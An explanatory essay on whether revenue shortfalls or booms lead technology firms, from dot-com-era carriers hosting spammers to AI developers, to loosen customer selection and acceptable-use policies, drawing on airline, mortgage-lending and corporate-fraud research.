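# Revenue pressure, customer choice and use policies in technology companies, from the dot-com crash to AI developers

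## How companies choose customers, and what a shortage of money changes

Customer selection is a company's choice of whom to sell to and whom to refuse. Technology companies practise it alongside acceptable-use policies, the published rules on what customers may not do with a product. An internet carrier may refuse to host spammers, a cloud company may turn away a police force, and an AI developer may sell to almost anyone but forbid them to design weapons with its model. Each refusal loses the company some income. A company loosens its standards when it accepts customers or uses it previously refused, or stops enforcing a rule that stays on paper. Cases from the internet carriers of 2000 to the AI developers of 2026 raise the question of whether companies loosen their standards because money is short, or because money is plentiful and few people are watching.

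### Refusals, rules and exceptions

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud unit to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year, and it wanted a foothold. But a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal because they thought a system trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. The committee also decided to skip all deals involving creditworthiness until researchers had made progress on the problem. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), which revealed the episode, also reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic IBM's AI ethics board turned down a client that wanted face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings.

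Companies also have deployment norms, written and unwritten standards for where, to whom and with what safeguards they release a product. A Microsoft panel spent more than two years debating software that copies a person's voice from a short sample. The panel approved full release in February 2021, on condition that someone verify the speaker's consent and that trained staff approve each purchase.

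Unlike a refusal to sell, an acceptable-use policy binds customers after the sale. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of foundation models (large AI models that people adapt to many tasks) as they stood in April 2024. Together, the policies contained 127 distinct restrictions. All of them banned illegal content and 26 banned disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons and only seven mentioned surveillance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had 69 restrictions, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Nine start-ups banned political uses such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Klyman argues that developers write these rules largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. If so, a policy's value to a company depends partly on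 how much the company has to lose.

The differences persisted after the survey. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five AI providers in November 2025 and found that only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, banned developing weapons.

A side exception is a private contract term that frees one customer from the published rules. AT&T's anti-spam policy called spam "an unacceptable use of the AT&T IP Network", but in February 2000 someone at AT&T signed a contract to host websites for a reseller, NevadaHosting, that explicitly allowed spam advertising those sites as long as it was sent through other networks. Anti-spam campaigners called such deals "pink contracts". According to IT World Canada's *PSINet and AT&T caught serving up spam*, the contract became public when the Spamhaus Project, a British anti-spam group, put a copy on its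 website. AT&T confirmed that the document was authentic, but called it invalid and blamed a sales representative acting without authorisation. Spamhaus's project manager, Steve Linford, did not believe this and said AT&T had made the contract to get round its own policy.

Some exceptions to use policies are public. Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* that its contracts would let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, while its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. Exceptions for commercial customers are harder to track. Klyman notes that corporate clients, unlike individual users, may negotiate looser terms, and that custom contracts are not public.

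Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a customer who breaks the rules may face a warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists comparable penalties for models that anyone can download. Meta can terminate the licence for Llama 4, and Alibaba's policy for Qwen provides for warnings and removal. It is doubtful how effective the penalties for downloadable models are because, as Klyman points out, developers have few ways of seeing what people do with a model on their own machines.

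A policy can stay unchanged on paper while enforcement stops, or never starts. AT&T's anti-spam policy forbade spam throughout its contract with NevadaHosting, whose sites, by Linford's account, drew a few thousand complaints between February and August 2000 before AT&T cancelled the contract. The AI developer xAI had terms against endangering children and violating privacy when users of its Grok model began producing sexualised images of women and children. They produced at least 20,000 in less than three weeks from 25 December 2025. xAI said it would suspend such users, but Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that little had been done. Neither account establishes that a need for money was the reason for the lack of enforcement.

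A company can stop enforcing its use policies without announcing it, by employing fewer people to do the work. Klyman observed in 2024 that companies had shrunk the trust and safety teams that enforce use policies even as they hurried models to market. Bove (2023) reported related cuts in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, though ethics staff mostly advise on products and do not police customers.

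Outsiders can rarely check how companies enforce their use policies. Klyman found that Google had disclosed taking no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, which could mean that nobody broke the rules or that nobody looked for violations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they make public. All 13 published their prohibited uses, but only Anthropic earned full marks on the index's five measures of use policies, which include enforcement methods and statistics. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 measures and made others stricter.

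### Four kinds of revenue pressure

Revenue pressure is any strong need for more income soon, and it has at least four sources. In an economy-wide recession, such as that of 2008–09, nearly all kinds of customers cut their spending together. An industry slump affects one industry while the rest of the economy may be doing well, as happened to internet companies after 2000. The word "downturn" covers both. Financial distress means a single company may be unable to pay its debts, which can happen even in a good year for other companies. Heavy spending during a boom can also create pressure, even when sales are rising fast, because a company that has committed to buildings, chips or salaries based on expected sales needs those sales to happen.

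A company can face several of these sources of pressure at once, but they affect different parts of the decision. In an industry slump, rivals are chasing the same few customers, so a company that refuses one will probably lose the sale to a competitor without preventing anything. Financial distress changes who bears the losses if things go wrong, while a boom affects how likely anyone is to notice the problem.

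### The arithmetic of a risky customer

Suppose a customer offers $5 million, and the sale carries a 10% chance of a scandal that would cost the company $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million, twice what the customer would pay, so a financially sound company refuses.

A company with a 60% chance of failing before the scandal breaks would accept the same offer. If it fails, its owners will already have lost their investment, so they lose nothing more from the scandal. They bear the loss only if the company survives, which has a 40% chance, so their share of the expected loss is $4 million.

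In a boom, journalists, regulators and investors watch companies less closely. If this lowers the sound company's chance of exposure from 10% to 4%, its expected loss drops to $4 million, and it accepts too.

| Situation | Payment | Chance of scandal | Chance company survives to pay | Expected loss it bears | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound company, normal scrutiny | $5m | 10% | 100% | $10m | Refuse |
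| Company near failure, normal scrutiny | $5m | 10% | 40% | $4m | Accept |
| Sound company, boom with little scrutiny | $5m | 4% | 100% | $4m | Accept |

In general, a company that cares only about its own money accepts a customer when R > (1 − f) × p × L, where R is the payment, f is the chance that the company fails before a scandal would occur, p is the chance of a scandal and L is its cost. With these figures, the company switches from refusing to accepting once f rises above 50% or p falls below 5%.

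When the company near failure accepts the customer, the expected cost of the scandal is still $10 million, but $6 million of it falls on creditors or on injured people who find nobody left to sue. In the boom, the expected cost to the company really has fallen by $6 million because the company is less likely to be caught, but the customer may do just as much harm as before.

Real companies depart from this calculation in several ways. If the $5 million keeps the company alive, it is worth more than $5 million to the owners, which makes them more likely to accept the customer. But lenders watch a struggling borrower closely. If their attention raised the chance of exposure from 10% to 15%, the company near failure would bear 40% of $15 million, or $6 million, and would refuse the customer instead. The individuals who make these decisions also have their own interests. A salesperson who expects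 to change jobs before any scandal breaks can expect to avoid much of the harm, as the owners of a failing company can, even if the employer is healthy. A founder whose name will outlive the firm may bear the harm even after the firm is gone.

If a shortage of money loosens standards, changes should come after income falls, the weakest companies should change first, and the old rules should have some chance of returning when income recovers. If plentiful money loosens standards, changes should come in good years, at strong companies as well as weak ones, and should stop when scrutiny returns, which is often when the boom ends. Both predictions can be right about the same company. A developer that spends heavily in a boom on borrowed money may face a real risk of failure and little scrutiny at the same time, and with both sets of figures above, its share of the expected loss would be just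 $1.6 million.

The timing of a case is therefore easy to misread. AT&T signed its contract with NevadaHosting in February 2000, during the boom and a month before the Nasdaq stock index peaked. Spamhaus published the contract after the market had turned, so anyone who dated the case by the headlines would wrongly attribute it to the crash.

### Four questions for every case

An account of the pressure has to name one or more of the four sources and point to something measurable, such as falling sales, a debt coming due or spending far ahead of income. "The company wanted more money" is not enough, because that is true of every company.

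Linking a looser policy to revenue pressure requires knowing what changed and whether the change came before or after the pressure. A loosening that came first needs another explanation, unless managers saw trouble in the accounts before the public did. A single revision can also loosen one rule and sharpen others. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and in force from 12 November, sharpened its scattered rules against fake accounts and fabricated news sites and gathered them into one section. It also ended a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. It is therefore safer to judge each clause than to call a whole policy looser or stricter. Anthropic attributes its yearly revisions to the changing abilities of its models and to feedback from customers. Customer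 feedback is one of the ordinary ways a wish for sales could influence a policy, though that is no evidence that it did so here.

Who made these decisions varied by company. Google had a committee that could overrule the sales side. AT&T attributed its pink contract to one sales representative, and PSINet, another internet carrier with such a contract, blamed a junior employee who it said was "too young and too green" to catch the clause. Blaming a junior is convenient for the company, and Spamhaus rejected both explanations. If they were true, though, one inexperienced person could sign away a published policy.

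A law, a court, staff, customers, publicity, or the return of money might reverse or stop the change. AT&T cancelled its contract after months of complaints, before Spamhaus published anything. Refusals can also be reversed, and some are only postponements. Google's committee told the sales team that the company aimed to build credit-related products someday, once research on bias had caught up.

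### What leaks and what stays quiet

The main weakness of the evidence is that most cases are public only because somebody leaked them. Spamhaus, for example, obtained two contracts that the carriers had meant to keep private. A company that turns down the same offer usually leaves no trace, because there is no contract to leak, no victim to complain, and little reason for a salesperson to tell a reporter about a deal that never happened.

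Counting only publicly known cases can be badly misleading. In an invented example, 100 companies face the same pressure, and 10 loosen their rules while 90 hold firm. Half of the loosenings leak, and two of the refusals become public. A researcher who collected every known case would have five loosenings and two refusals, and might conclude that about 70% of companies give way under pressure, when the true figure is 10%.

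The refusals that become public are also a skewed sample. Google, IBM and Microsoft described theirs to Reuters in interviews with the executives who ran the ethics committees, and those executives had reason to pick examples that made the committees look good. Acceptances that were never publicized are missing too, and nobody knows how many there are.

Leaks are probably also more common in downturns, because bankruptcy courts make contracts public and people who have just lost their jobs are freer to talk than people waiting for their shares to rise. A collection of leaked cases would then contain too many from downturns, and would make a shortage of money look like the cause even if companies loosen their rules just as much in booms. Individual cases can still show the order of events, who signed, and what made a company stop, but not how often companies loosen their rules. Statistical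 studies of industries such as airlines and lending are better evidence for that, because researchers can count the firms that behaved well along with those that did not.

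## What studies of airlines, lenders and corporate fraud found

Economists have tested whether companies loosen their standards when money is short and when it is plentiful, but they have not tested this on technology companies' choice of customers. Most of their evidence that a shortage of money lowers standards comes from airlines, because the US government publishes figures on lost bags, late flights and accidents for both healthy and failing carriers. Their evidence on plentiful money comes from accounting fraud and mortgage lending.

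### Debt and the temptation to skimp

Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed why debt can lead a company to lower the quality of its products. Their theory applies to products that customers cannot judge until they have used them. A company that quietly lowers quality saves money at once but loses customers later, when they notice. If it has no debt, its owners get the saving but also bear the loss, so they usually have good reason to keep quality up. If it has heavy debts and defaults before customers notice, the owners have already benefited from the saving, and the lenders take over a business with a damaged reputation. Owners therefore care less about future customers as default becomes more likely, just as the owners in the worked example of the risky customer cared less about a future scandal.

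There is an exception. Where a company's assets would sell for a lot in liquidation, debt may make its promise of quality more believable.

### Airlines close to default

Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, tested the theory on 21 US airlines from 1997 to 2008, eight of which went bankrupt at least once. They estimated each airline's chance of default in each quarter from its debts and share price swings. They then estimated how much worse an airline's service becomes when its chance of defaulting in the next quarter rises from zero to 60%, and how service changes when the airline enters bankruptcy.

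| | Financially healthy | 60% chance of default | In bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Average delay of a late flight | 52 minutes | 65 minutes | 43 minutes |

The figures for healthy airlines are averages for the whole sample, and the delay figures are based on the assumption that the share of flights arriving late stays the same. Fares were 28% lower at a 60% chance of default than at a zero chance, and they fell further in bankruptcy.

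Cause and effect may run the other way, since an airline that loses bags may lose passengers and go broke. Comparing each airline with itself over time, and allowing for whatever affected all airlines in a given quarter, solves only part of this problem. Phillips and Sertsios therefore used a measure that raises the risk of default without directly affecting service, the share of an airline's assets that lenders could recover if it closed. An airline that bought many planes on credit in the past has a high share, carries more debt and cannot quickly sell the planes when business turns bad. Owning planes should not in itself make it lose bags. The estimates in the table use only the part of default risk that this share predicts.

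Without that step, the effects on bags and delays were smaller and not statistically significant. Airlines with many planes might also give different service for reasons unrelated to their finances. Phillips and Sertsios reply that the same measure is associated with worse service in distress and better service in bankruptcy, which is hard to explain if owning planes affects service directly. But when they repeated the analysis of delays route by route and accounted for all of an airline's routes sharing the same finances, the effect of distress was no longer statistically significant, and the effect of bankruptcy was only barely so. With only 21 airlines, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

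The improvement in bankruptcy is surprising because a bankrupt airline still has little money. Under Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, the airline stops paying most of its lenders and can take out new loans by promising to repay the new lenders first. Its managers have to convince a judge that the business can survive. Its creditors may soon own it, so they too have reason to care about next year's passengers. Everyone in charge therefore has to think further ahead than they did in distress, when they were thinking about the next few months.

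Phillips and Sertsios see the fare cuts as evidence that distressed airlines skimp on service because their owners have short horizons, and not simply because they cannot afford good service. An airline does not need cash to cut its fares, but it may cut them to take passengers from rivals while it still can. This evidence is only suggestive, because an airline that has run out of cash might also cut fares to fill seats immediately.

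### Safeguards that need money up front

Hedging makes it easier to tell whether a company wants to take a risk or cannot afford protection. Airlines hedge by fixing the price of some of next year's fuel in advance. Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan (2012), in *Dynamic Risk Management*, collected hedging figures from the annual reports of 23 US airlines for 1996 to 2009 and tracked them through ten episodes of distress. The average airline had hedged about 30% of its coming fuel bill two years before distress, about 25% one year before, and less than 5% in the year distress began. Two years later, the share had recovered to almost 20%.

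Rampini and colleagues think struggling airlines hedge less of their fuel because they need their cash and collateral to keep flying and can't spare the collateral that sellers of hedges want, rather than because owners with little left to lose are gambling on cheaper fuel. None of the airlines mentioned difficulty providing collateral in their reports two years before distress, but 70% did in the year it began. America West hedged between 12% and 35% of its fuel from 1998 to 2000, but only 3% after its credit rating collapsed in 2001, when it warned investors that it might not be able to provide the cash collateral.

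Annual reports are weak evidence of whether airlines hedged less in order to gamble with their lenders' money, because no airline would admit to that in one. Two other facts are more persuasive evidence that they did not. Airlines with less net worth hedged less even when they were nowhere near distress and had little reason to gamble. Lenders, who would lose most from a gamble, also did not push airlines to hedge. When Delta was in bankruptcy in 2005, the court allowed it to hedge up to 30% of its fuel, and Delta needed further approval from the court or the creditors' committee to hedge more. The creditors apparently worried more about losing collateral than about the price of fuel.

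So a company may drop a safeguard even if it does not want to take risks, because the safeguard costs money now and the danger comes later.

### Accidents and the price of fuel

*Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) examined 1,628 accidents and serious incidents on US commercial airlines between June 1990 and December 2014. The study used industry-wide pressures, such as jet fuel prices and interest rates, instead of each airline's finances. This has the advantage that an accident at one airline does not change them.

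When fuel prices rose by 10%, the number of accidents three months later rose by 8% to 9%, or roughly one more accident every two months, given a typical month of five. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market also preceded more accidents. Growth in industrial production had no detectable effect, which bears on the idea that downturns loosen standards. Expensive fuel and expensive borrowing hurt safety, and both can occur without a recession. Fuel prices climbed from 2002 until the middle of 2008, mostly while the US economy was growing. The fuel result is also the most fragile of the three, because it appears only at a delay of three months among those Stamolampros tried.

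Stamolampros tested whether managers cut corners or worried staff made more mistakes, using a proxy for each. The proxy for cutting corners was the number of workplace safety breaches per government inspection. Breaches rose with fuel prices and interest rates, and months with more breaches had more accidents. The proxy for staff morale was the ratings airline employees gave their employers on Glassdoor, which did not predict accidents. These results suggest that managers cut corners, but the ratings covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for the breaches, so the lack of an effect for staff morale is weak evidence.

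Earlier research found a less simple pattern. Stamolampros cites 2013 work by Madsen in which airlines close to their profit targets had worse accident records than those far above or below them. A manager who can just reach the target by cutting maintenance may be more tempted to do so than one who would miss it anyway.

### Why companies cheat when times are good

Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, built a mathematical model in which fraud is common in good times even though investors and managers are perfectly rational. Each investor meets a company seeking money, and only the company's manager knows whether its project is good or bad. The investor sees a free public report and can pay for an investigation that reveals the truth. The manager of a company with a bad project can pay to doctor the report, which makes it more likely to look good.

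The investor wants to avoid losses and does not care about catching fraud for its own sake. Investigating is better than funding blindly when (1 − q) × N > m, where q is the chance, given the report, that the company is good, N is the loss from funding a bad company, and m is the cost of investigating.

In an example with invented figures, a good project earns the investor $20 million, a bad one loses $40 million and an investigation costs $4 million, so the investor stops investigating once 90% sure that a company is good. Good companies produce a good report 80% of the time, honest bad companies 20% of the time and dishonest bad companies 50% of the time. The outcome depends on the share of companies seeking money that are good, which represents how good the times are in the model.

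| Share of companies that are good | The model's name for it | What investors do | Fraud by bad companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 69% | No-Trust | Investigate or reject everyone | None |
| 69–85% | Skeptical | Investigate all bad reports and some good ones | Some, rising |
| 85–96% | Trust-Signals | Fund good reports unchecked, investigate bad ones | All of them |
| 96–97% | Optimistic | Fund good reports and some bad ones unchecked | Some, falling |
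| Above 97% | Fund-Everything | Fund everyone unchecked | None |

Fraud benefits a company only when a good report gets it funded without further investigation and a bad report does not. In poor times investors investigate even if the report is good, and in the very best times they fund companies even if the report is bad. In this example, the average company is worth funding once two-thirds of companies are good, so all the fraud happens in good times.

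Cheaper investigation does not eliminate fraud. If the cost falls to $2 million, investors stay alert for longer, and the range in which some companies cheat rises from 69–97% to 83–99%. Better disclosure can even make fraud more common, because a forged report is worth more when investors trust reports more.

The model also explains why so much fraud comes to light just after a boom. Suppose everyone believes that 90% of companies are good, but the true share has fallen to 60%. Bad companies act on this belief, so all of them cheat, and there are 40 cheats in every 100 companies instead of the expected 10. If people had known the true share, investors would have investigated every company and none would have cheated.

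Povel and colleagues illustrate the pattern with the late 1990s. Investors were so keen on internet companies that few needed to lie, while the big accounting scandals came from telecoms companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing, which investors liked but still examined. This example doesn't test the pattern, because the two industries were chosen after the event.

In *Corporate fraud and business conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) studied US companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. Fraud became more common as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less common when their optimism was extreme. In a Carlson School of Management article, *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013), Winton explained the drop by pointing to the many companies that went public without revenue: "If investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit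 fraud."

Wang and colleagues found two mechanisms. One is the weaker checking that the model describes, and the other is executive pay that rewards short-term results. This kind of pay also varies with investors' optimism. It can have an effect even if outsiders are watching, because it changes what people inside the company stand to gain.

### Mortgage lenders in a boom

Fraud is an extreme form of loosening standards, and it is illegal. A mortgage lender that accepts riskier borrowers is a closer parallel to a technology company that accepts a customer it would once have refused. Researchers can also count lenders' refusals, because the federal Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders in metropolitan areas to report the applications they receive, including those they turn down.

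*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) used more than 50 million applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. Subprime lenders, who serve people with poor or short credit records, refused a smaller share of applicants where applications grew faster. A rise of one standard deviation in the number of applications cut their refusal rate by 4 percentage points. Late payments later rose more sharply in the areas with faster growth. Lenders to borrowers with good credit records refused slightly more people as applications grew, but this link disappeared once the researchers allowed for changes in who was applying.

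To check whether fewer refusals only reflected better applicants, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues used nearly five million applications from 2000 to estimate how income, loan size and other recorded traits affected the chance of refusal. They then used those estimates to predict refusals in later years, and found that subprime lenders in fast-growing areas turned away fewer people than predicted. They had no credit scores, so they could have missed some differences between applicants. Lenient lenders might also have attracted more applications, which the researchers tried to rule out by using growth in the ordinary mortgage market as a stand-in for demand.

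As in the fraud model, one reason for the pattern is that banks gain less from checking applicants in a boom, when many are new to borrowing and have not been refused by anyone. In a quiet market, a stranger who asks for a loan may well have been refused by another bank.

Competition seems to be another reason refusals fell. Established subprime lenders refused fewer people as new lenders gained a share of their local market. The new lenders paid 2.7% on what they owed, compared with 2.9% for the established firms. A boom could therefore feel like a threat to an established lender's income, even though the market as a whole was growing. In areas where applications fell, refusals showed no link with applications, so the study offers no sign that lenders relaxed their standards when business declined. However, it covers only years of a housing boom, so it provides little evidence about a slump.

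Berger and Udell (2003), in *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour*, offer a less calculating explanation, which is that lenders forget. Loan officers who lived through a wave of bad loans retire or move on, and their replacements have never seen one. Internal reviewers also have fewer failures by which to judge the officers' work. In over 200,000 yearly observations of US banks from 1980 to 2000, Berger and Udell found that each year since a bank's worst year for bad loans added about half a percentage point to the annual growth of its business lending. After five years the extra growth was 2.65 points, against an average of 6.5%. The effect held after they controlled for conditions that affected all banks in a given year, so a bank's own history mattered as well as the national cycle.

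Faster lending does not always mean looser standards, though. Banks' interest margins changed by less than a hundredth of a percentage point for each extra year. Berger and Udell concede that this could be evidence against their idea, or could mean that managers charged more to cover risks their loan officers were missing.

### When the frauds come to light

Investigators are more active at some times than others, which distorts any count of misconduct by date. In *The Stock Market Response to a "Regulatory Sine Curve"*, Sun, Tam and Young (2020) measured the attention of financial regulators since 1900 by counting articles about financial regulation in three US newspapers. Their index rises in recessions and falls as the economy recovers. Since 1985 its correlation with economic growth has been −0.57, or −0.60 for a narrower version that counts articles on investigations and penalties. Journalists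 may write more about regulators during a crisis, so the index is only a rough guide to what regulators do.

If investigators look harder for fraud after a crash, they will find frauds that began in the boom, and a list ordered by date of discovery will make those frauds look like a result of the crash. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which detection gets stronger as fraud gets more severe, so a year with many discoveries may have had more fraud, more policing, or both.

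### From lost bags to software customers

The airline results apply best to the enforcement of use policies. Enforcement is as hard for outsiders to see as a baggage system is for a passenger buying a ticket. Staff who review how customers use a product cost money now and prevent trouble later, so they are easy to cut for the same reason that struggling airlines stop hedging. Accepting customers the company used to refuse is a different decision because it brings in money, and none of the airline studies measured anything like it. Maksimovic and Titman's theory still gives a reason to expect it from companies in financial distress, but the evidence is indirect.

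Airlines and software companies also differ in whom they harm. A passenger whose bag goes missing can fly with another airline next time, but a person spied on with a company's software is not a customer it could lose. The risk of losing customers therefore restrains a healthy software company much less than a healthy airline. That leaves publicity, the law, and objections from its own staff and customers to restrain it.

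For the same reason, the improvement in service during bankruptcy may not carry over to software companies. Bankrupt airlines gave better service because they needed their passengers back. A bankrupt software company needs its customers back too, and if some of them are doing harm, winning them back could mean asking fewer questions about how they use its products. Creditors might not object, judging by how Delta's creditors guarded their collateral. This is an inference that can't be tested with the airline data.

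The studies of booms have a similar gap, because investors in the fraud model investigate to protect their own money. They have much less reason, in a boom or not, to ask whether a profitable customer is harming somebody else. A boom would therefore have to loosen customer selection mainly by distracting journalists, regulators and staff, which is harder to measure. The findings on lending seem easier to apply to technology companies. New AI developers with cheap capital could put the same pressure on established ones that new lenders put on old ones, and a company that has hired most of its staff since its last scandal may have forgotten what it learned. But lenders have a financial reason for caution that software companies lack, since a bad borrower eventually costs the lender money, unless the lender has sold the loan, whereas a harmful software customer may pay every bill on time.

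The effect sizes in these studies cannot be applied to software companies. Nobody publishes a figure for harm per thousand software customers, and no law like the mortgage disclosure law requires software companies to report which customers they turn away.

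## Internet companies after the dot-com crash: spam, pornography and personal data

The evidence on how technology companies choose customers in a slump consists of individual cases, several of them from the dot-com crash. Share prices of internet companies began to fall in the spring of 2000, and over the next year start-ups ran out of cash, online advertising shrank and carriers struggled to repay the debt from building their networks. In the same period, campaigners and reporters revealed that large carriers were selling to spammers and that Yahoo was selling pornography, and a failed toy shop tried to sell its customers' details. Several of these practices began while money was still plentiful, so the crash cannot explain all of them.

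### What the spammers bought

Pink contracts are named after the colour of Spam, the tinned luncheon meat. AT&T's contract with NevadaHosting was one page long. According to O'Reilly's *Spamhaus Takes on Sue You Net*, a chapter from a book on the spam trade, AT&T agreed not to cut NevadaHosting off because of spam sent from other networks. A general manager at AT&T signed the contract. This is hard to reconcile with the company's explanation that a sales representative had prepared it without authority, although the manager may have signed it without reading it closely.

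AT&T had cancelled the contract early but still demanded the remaining payments. In revenge, Ronnie Scelson, a Louisiana spammer whose business partner ran NevadaHosting, faxed a copy to a Spamhaus volunteer, and Spamhaus published it on 31 October 2000. The publicity led AT&T to acknowledge that it had violated its own spam policy, as Smith relayed from News.com. The company also started teaching its sales staff about spammers, a spokesman said in E-Commerce Times' *Major ISPs Boot Spammers*.

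PSINet agreed to provide Scelson's spam business, Cajunnet, with a line fast enough to send more than 200 million messages a day. Cajunnet could send commercial email "in mass quantity" as long as none of it advertised pornography, and PSINet would forward any complaints to Cajunnet instead of handling them. In recognition of the risk, Cajunnet agreed to a non-refundable deposit of $27,000. Scelson said he paid $40,000 a month for a line of this kind; by that figure, the deposit equaled about three weeks' payments.

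PSINet blamed a junior employee, but accounts of the employee's job vary. O'Reilly's chapter describes a salesman, IT World Canada a member of the commercial contracts group, and E-Commerce Times a lawyer who did not know the company's anti-spam policy. It is hard to believe that nobody senior noticed a contract that set a deposit for the risk and made the customer responsible for handling complaints, even if a newcomer could easily have missed one clause. Spamhaus had only an unsigned copy, which another campaigner had taken from one of Scelson's computers, so it gave the document to a reporter, and PSINet confirmed the deal.

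PSINet ended its contract after the press reports. It also rewrote its abuse policy to name practices such as hosting sites advertised by spam, and promised to train sales staff to reject changes that weakened the policy. Its spokesman, Robert Leahy, compared screening customers to the background check on someone buying a gun, and said the company had not done it because "from a commercial position it's just not a viable thing to do."

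### Before and after the market turned

PSINet fits the theory that a company close to failure will accept a customer that a healthy one would refuse. It was already short of money when the contract came to light, and it filed for bankruptcy in mid-2001. AT&T did the opposite of what the theory predicts, signing its contract during the boom and cancelling it after the market had turned.

Other carriers had also tolerated spammers during the boom. Cajunnet said through a spokesman that it had previously had contracts with AT&T, Sprint and UUNET, then one of the largest internet providers. In March 1998, campaigners counted nearly one million unresolved complaints about abuse of UUNET's dial-up accounts and mail servers. Steve Linford of Spamhaus put a parody of UUNET's logo on a website, and UUNET's lawyers threatened to sue. Linford published their letters, and other campaigners copied them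 across the web. UUNET withdrew the threat, reorganised its abuse department and began acting on complaints.

The crash may still have made pink contracts more common. In April 2001 Techdirt's *ISPs Signing Spammers To Pink Contracts* summarised an article which found that struggling providers were charging spammers extra to cover the risk of ignoring their own policies. The provider in that case was reselling service from a larger carrier, Verio, which was not told about the deal until complaints arrived. This is the most direct evidence linking pink contracts to the slump, but it is a short summary of a report on one dispute, with no count of how many providers signed such contracts before or after the crash.

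Some of these contracts were hard to end. Woeber's mailing-list message *Re* quotes a CNET report on PaeTec, a carrier that had signed an addendum allowing the marketing firm MonsterHut to send "targeted" emails. PaeTec could end the agreement only if more than 2% of messages drew complaints. A mailing to a million people could produce 20,000 complaints without breaking the contract, and since most people delete junk mail without complaining, few campaigns would reach the limit. CNET reported that the addendum gave MonsterHut leverage in court. A company that hurriedly signs a private exception can therefore remain bound by it after it no longer needs the money.

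### Savvis, MCI and the blocklist

A healthy company can also acquire a failing one's customers. Savvis, a US carrier that served the New York Stock Exchange, had a good record on spam until January 2004, when it bought the bankrupt American arm of Cable & Wireless for $155 million. About 3,000 business customers came with the purchase, including 95 major spammers. *Spammers given boot by net host* (Bomford, 2004) reported that Savvis had 148 of them by September.

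Alif Terranson, whose job at Savvis was to keep the network clean, wrote a 200-page report objecting to the spammers. He told the BBC that a vice president had ordered staff to leave the Cable & Wireless customers alone because "they are profitable and they are off limits". Executives also discussed hiding the spammers by changing their names or internet addresses. Terranson put the income from them at up to $2 million a month, while the chief executive, Rob McCormick, said it was a tenth of that. McCormick blamed the previous owner, but Savvis had added 53 spammers to the 95 it inherited.

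Spamhaus ended this within days. Its blocklist of internet addresses from which other networks refuse mail protected about 260 million users by then, and Linford threatened to put all of Savvis on it. After three long conversations on one Friday, Savvis agreed to remove the spammers, and McCormick promised to do so within ten days.

The threat of blocking was more certain and more immediate than the risk of bad publicity. A company that expects to fail before a scandal breaks can ignore that risk, but blocking would have disrupted email almost at once for every Savvis customer, including many of the world's largest banks. Even a company only months from failure would have lost more from that than it earned from spammers.

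In February 2005 Spamhaus accused MCI, which by then included UUNET, of hosting 187 spam gangs, and estimated that the carrier earned $5 million a year from them (Wagner, 2005, *Spamhaus Accuses MCI of Hosting Spam Gangs*). Its main complaint was about Send-Safe.com, a site that sold software for sending junk mail through home computers taken over by a virus. Spamhaus said that viruses infected another 80,000 to 100,000 computers every week.

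MCI replied that it was not hosting Send-Safe. Timothy Vogel, who ran its legal team for technology, told the Washington Post that MCI leased internet addresses to another company, which hosted the site. He said MCI would act on evidence that Send-Safe itself was sending spam, but that advertising a product was speech MCI should not censor. A spokesman, Peter Lucht, said MCI would help take the site down if law enforcement found it illegal, and would not discuss the $5 million estimate. Linford answered, in SC Magazine's *MCI Worldcom fingered as spam badguy*, that Send-Safe was selling the program, not just advertising it, and compared this to the difference between talking about heroin and selling it.

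Linford's argument in that exchange is stronger, but MCI's position differed from AT&T's in 2000, when AT&T privately exempted one customer from its rule. By Linford's account, MCI's senior vice president Vint Cerf, a co-inventor of the internet's basic protocols, said that selling spam software did not break MCI's terms of service. If that is right, MCI had a weak rule and followed it. There is no evidence that MCI had weakened the rule to earn more.

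The money alone is also a poor explanation for why MCI kept Send-Safe on its network. MCI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, so $5 million was roughly 0.025% of it. That could matter to a sales team with a target, but hardly to the company's survival. The timing suggests that bankruptcy may have played a part. Send-Safe left in February 2005 after 18 months on the network, so it arrived around August 2003, when MCI was still in the bankruptcy that followed the WorldCom accounting fraud. Bankrupt airlines improved their service to win passengers back, but MCI probably had less reason to remove Send-Safe, because most of the people it harmed were not MCI's customers. However, Send-Safe stayed for most of a year after MCI left bankruptcy.

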